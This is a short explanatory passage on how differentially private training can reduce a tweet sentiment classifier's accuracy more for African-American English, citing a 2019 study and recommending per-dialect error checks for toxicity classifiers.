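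The loss of accuracy may also be unequal. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) used differentially private training on a model that classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell more for tweets in African-American English, which made up a small part of the training data, than for other tweets. This training limits the influence of each example and adds noise, which makes it harder for a model to learn from a small group. A platform that trains a toxicity classifier this way should therefore remeasure its false positive rate for each dialect.
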